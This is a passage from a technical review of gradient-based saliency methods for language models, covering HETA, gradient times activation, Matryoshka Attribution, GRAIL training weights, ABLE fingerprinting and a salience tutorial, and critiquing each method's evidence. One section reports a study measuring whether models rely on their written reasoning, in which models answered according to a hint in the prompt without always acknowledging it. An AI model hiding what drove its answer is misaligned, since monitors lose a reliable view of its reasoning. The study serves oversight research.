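M_i is the token's share of the attention that leads to the prediction, adjusted for the size of the vectors involved. The masking term measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the program masks the token, and β and γ are weights.

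Their argument for curvature uses the softplus function, f(u) = ln(1 + e^u), which is almost flat for very negative u. At u = −10 the slope is 0.000045, yet raising u to 1 raises f by 1.31. But the second derivative at u = −10 is also 0.000045. Using both derivatives, the estimated rise is

0.000045 × 11 + ½ × 0.000045 × 11² ≈ 0.003,

which is still about 400 times too small. The expansion that Pramanik and colleagues cite is exact only if it uses the curvature at some unknown point between the start and the end, whereas their method uses the curvature at the input. Curvature does help at the top of an isolated peak, where the slope is zero and the surface bends.

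HETA's curvature term would also help with negation if it covered pairs of words. For S = g(1 − 2n), where g stands for "good" and n for "not", the only nonzero second derivative involves both words. HETA's formula uses only each token's second derivatives with respect to its own embedding, so the curvature term is zero for both words. The masking term can detect what curvature misses in these examples, but it is a form of occlusion and needs an extra forward pass for each token.

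To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues joined a passage from a story to a passage from a science text, followed by a question about the science. A good map should favour the science passage. Their metric scales the scores to add up to 1, then subtracts the total on important words in the story from the total on important words in the science passage. Because HETA's scores are never negative, the result must lie between −1 and 1. The published values are 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and 3.35 to 3.78 for the next best method, so they must come from a different calculation or scale. This makes it hard to judge the size of HETA's advantage.

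The science passage also always comes second, closer to the question, so a method that scores recent tokens higher would do well. The table describes the marked words as human annotations, but two AI models produced them. The comparison includes integrated gradients, which scored below zero, but omits the gradient norm and gradient times input. The experiment therefore gives little reason to compute second derivatives instead of a plain gradient.

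### Gradient times activation inside the model

The same backward pass yields a gradient at every inner layer, and researchers use it to find which parts of a model affect an output. The usual score compares a unit's value h on the actual prompt b with its value on a similar prompt s that has a different answer:

score = (h(b) − h(s)) × ∂S/∂h.

This score estimates how much S would change if h(s) replaced h(b). A unit with a value of 1,000 on both prompts gets a score of zero. Massive activations, which barely vary with the text, therefore get small scores unless their gradients are very large.

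Achtibat and colleagues ranked units by AttnLRP relevance in Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model completed with "Arctic", one unit in layer 17 stood out, and it was most active on sentences about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another unit associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the units can affect the output, but a strongly amplified unit might do so even if it had played no part in the original answer.

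*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which combines four models with tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks the model's attention heads and other parts. The benchmark leaves the top-ranked parts unchanged, replaces the values of the rest with those from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

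Arora and colleagues' own method learns the ranking by giving every part an adjustable score, repeatedly picking a random number of parts to keep, and using gradient descent to adjust the scores so that the answers improve. They prove that the first step of this training amounts to a version of gradient times input, and that on average it gives a version of integrated gradients. The learned ranking did significantly better than gradient times input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

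These scores can exceed 1, because a reduced model may prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model. If the preference is −3 with no parts kept, 3 with all of them and 9 with a selection, the selection scores 12/6 = 2. Such a selection exaggerates the full model's behaviour rather than reproducing it, and this may account for part of the lead. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a second measure, based on how often the reduced model prefers the right answer. The results still suggest that a single gradient is a rough guide to which parts matter. But training produces one ranking for a whole task, so it does not replace a saliency map for a single prompt.

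### Weighting tokens in training

Pala and colleagues use gradient scores to train models on mathematics problems. In a common method called GRPO, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and training encourages the better ones and discourages the worse ones, with the same strength at every token. GRAIL varies the strength with

s_t = ‖∇L · e_t‖₂, multiplied number by number,

where L is the loss on the final answer and e_t is the embedding of token t. This score falls between the two main ones for text. With embedding (1, −1) and gradient (2, 2), the products are 2 and −2. Their sum, the dot product, is zero, but their norm is 2.83, so the score does not cancel. GRAIL then takes logarithms and rescales them, so that an average token has a weight of 1 and one that is a standard deviation above average has a weight of 1.5.

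On five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, GRAIL raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 points over GRPO. The published gains for the two Qwen3 models come from applying the weights only to wrong solutions, the best of three variants on those same benchmarks. Applying the weights to all solutions reduced the gain from 3.7 to 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 4.3 to 1.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

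Taking the gradient at the input embeddings worked best. In the smaller Qwen3 model, taking it at the second-to-last layer instead lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 53.4%, which suggests that the values of the scores matter. But GRAIL also gives the answer tokens the maximum weight of 5, and that alone may help. Shuffling the other weights among the tokens would show how much of the gain comes from saliency. Better training results support using the scores as training weights, but they don't show that the scores explain individual solutions.

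### Measuring reliance on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor them want to know whether the answer depends on that reasoning. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compute the gradient norm of the answer's loss at every token, then compare the prompt's share of the total with the reasoning's share. A large share on the prompt suggests that the model answered directly from the question instead of using its reasoning.

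They checked this with two models from 2025 on science questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. According to four AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient shares ranked the two models in the same order. One of the alternative measures, which blocks the model's access to its reasoning and records the change in the answer's probabilities, ranked them in the reverse order.

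This is only one comparison of two models, and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. The shares also depend on length. If every token has the same gradient norm, 2,000 tokens of reasoning after a 200-token prompt get 91% of the total. Anyone comparing models with this measure should check whether the more faithful one just writes longer reasoning.

### Comparing models and debugging prompts

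ABLE compares models by computing maps for 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compressing each model's scores into a short vector. A classifier using these vectors predicted with 86.7% accuracy whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. The best alternative reached 81.5%, although the two methods were about equal on a measure that does not depend on a cut-off. In a second test, the vectors helped to choose which model should answer each question, and 67.6% of the answers were correct, compared with 66.5% for an existing method and 60.5% for always using the best single model.

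These tests show that the maps work as fingerprints for identifying related models. Such models have similar weights, so almost any score that depends on the weights could reveal the relationship, even one that did not identify the words a model used.

Developers also use maps to improve prompts. Huang and colleagues applied AttnLRP to prompts that ask a language model to write optimisation algorithms. The example code in the prompt, and the instructions on how to use it, had the most influence on the code that the model wrote. The researchers therefore supplied established algorithms as examples and, with a simple search procedure, achieved the best average rank against six other methods in five of six settings. The result supports the advice to include good examples, but a developer might also have found that advice by trial and error. The result is only indirect evidence that the individual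 token scores were right.

*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, recommends treating a salience map as a source of hypotheses. The tool offers the gradient norm, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, and the tutorial advises against relying much on gradient times input for models other than LSTMs. In one example, a small sentiment classifier labels a review of an actress's performance as negative, and both the gradient norm and integrated gradients give significant weight to "actress" and "her". A developer might suspect sexism, but changing the words to "actor" and "his" leaves the prediction and its confidence almost the same.
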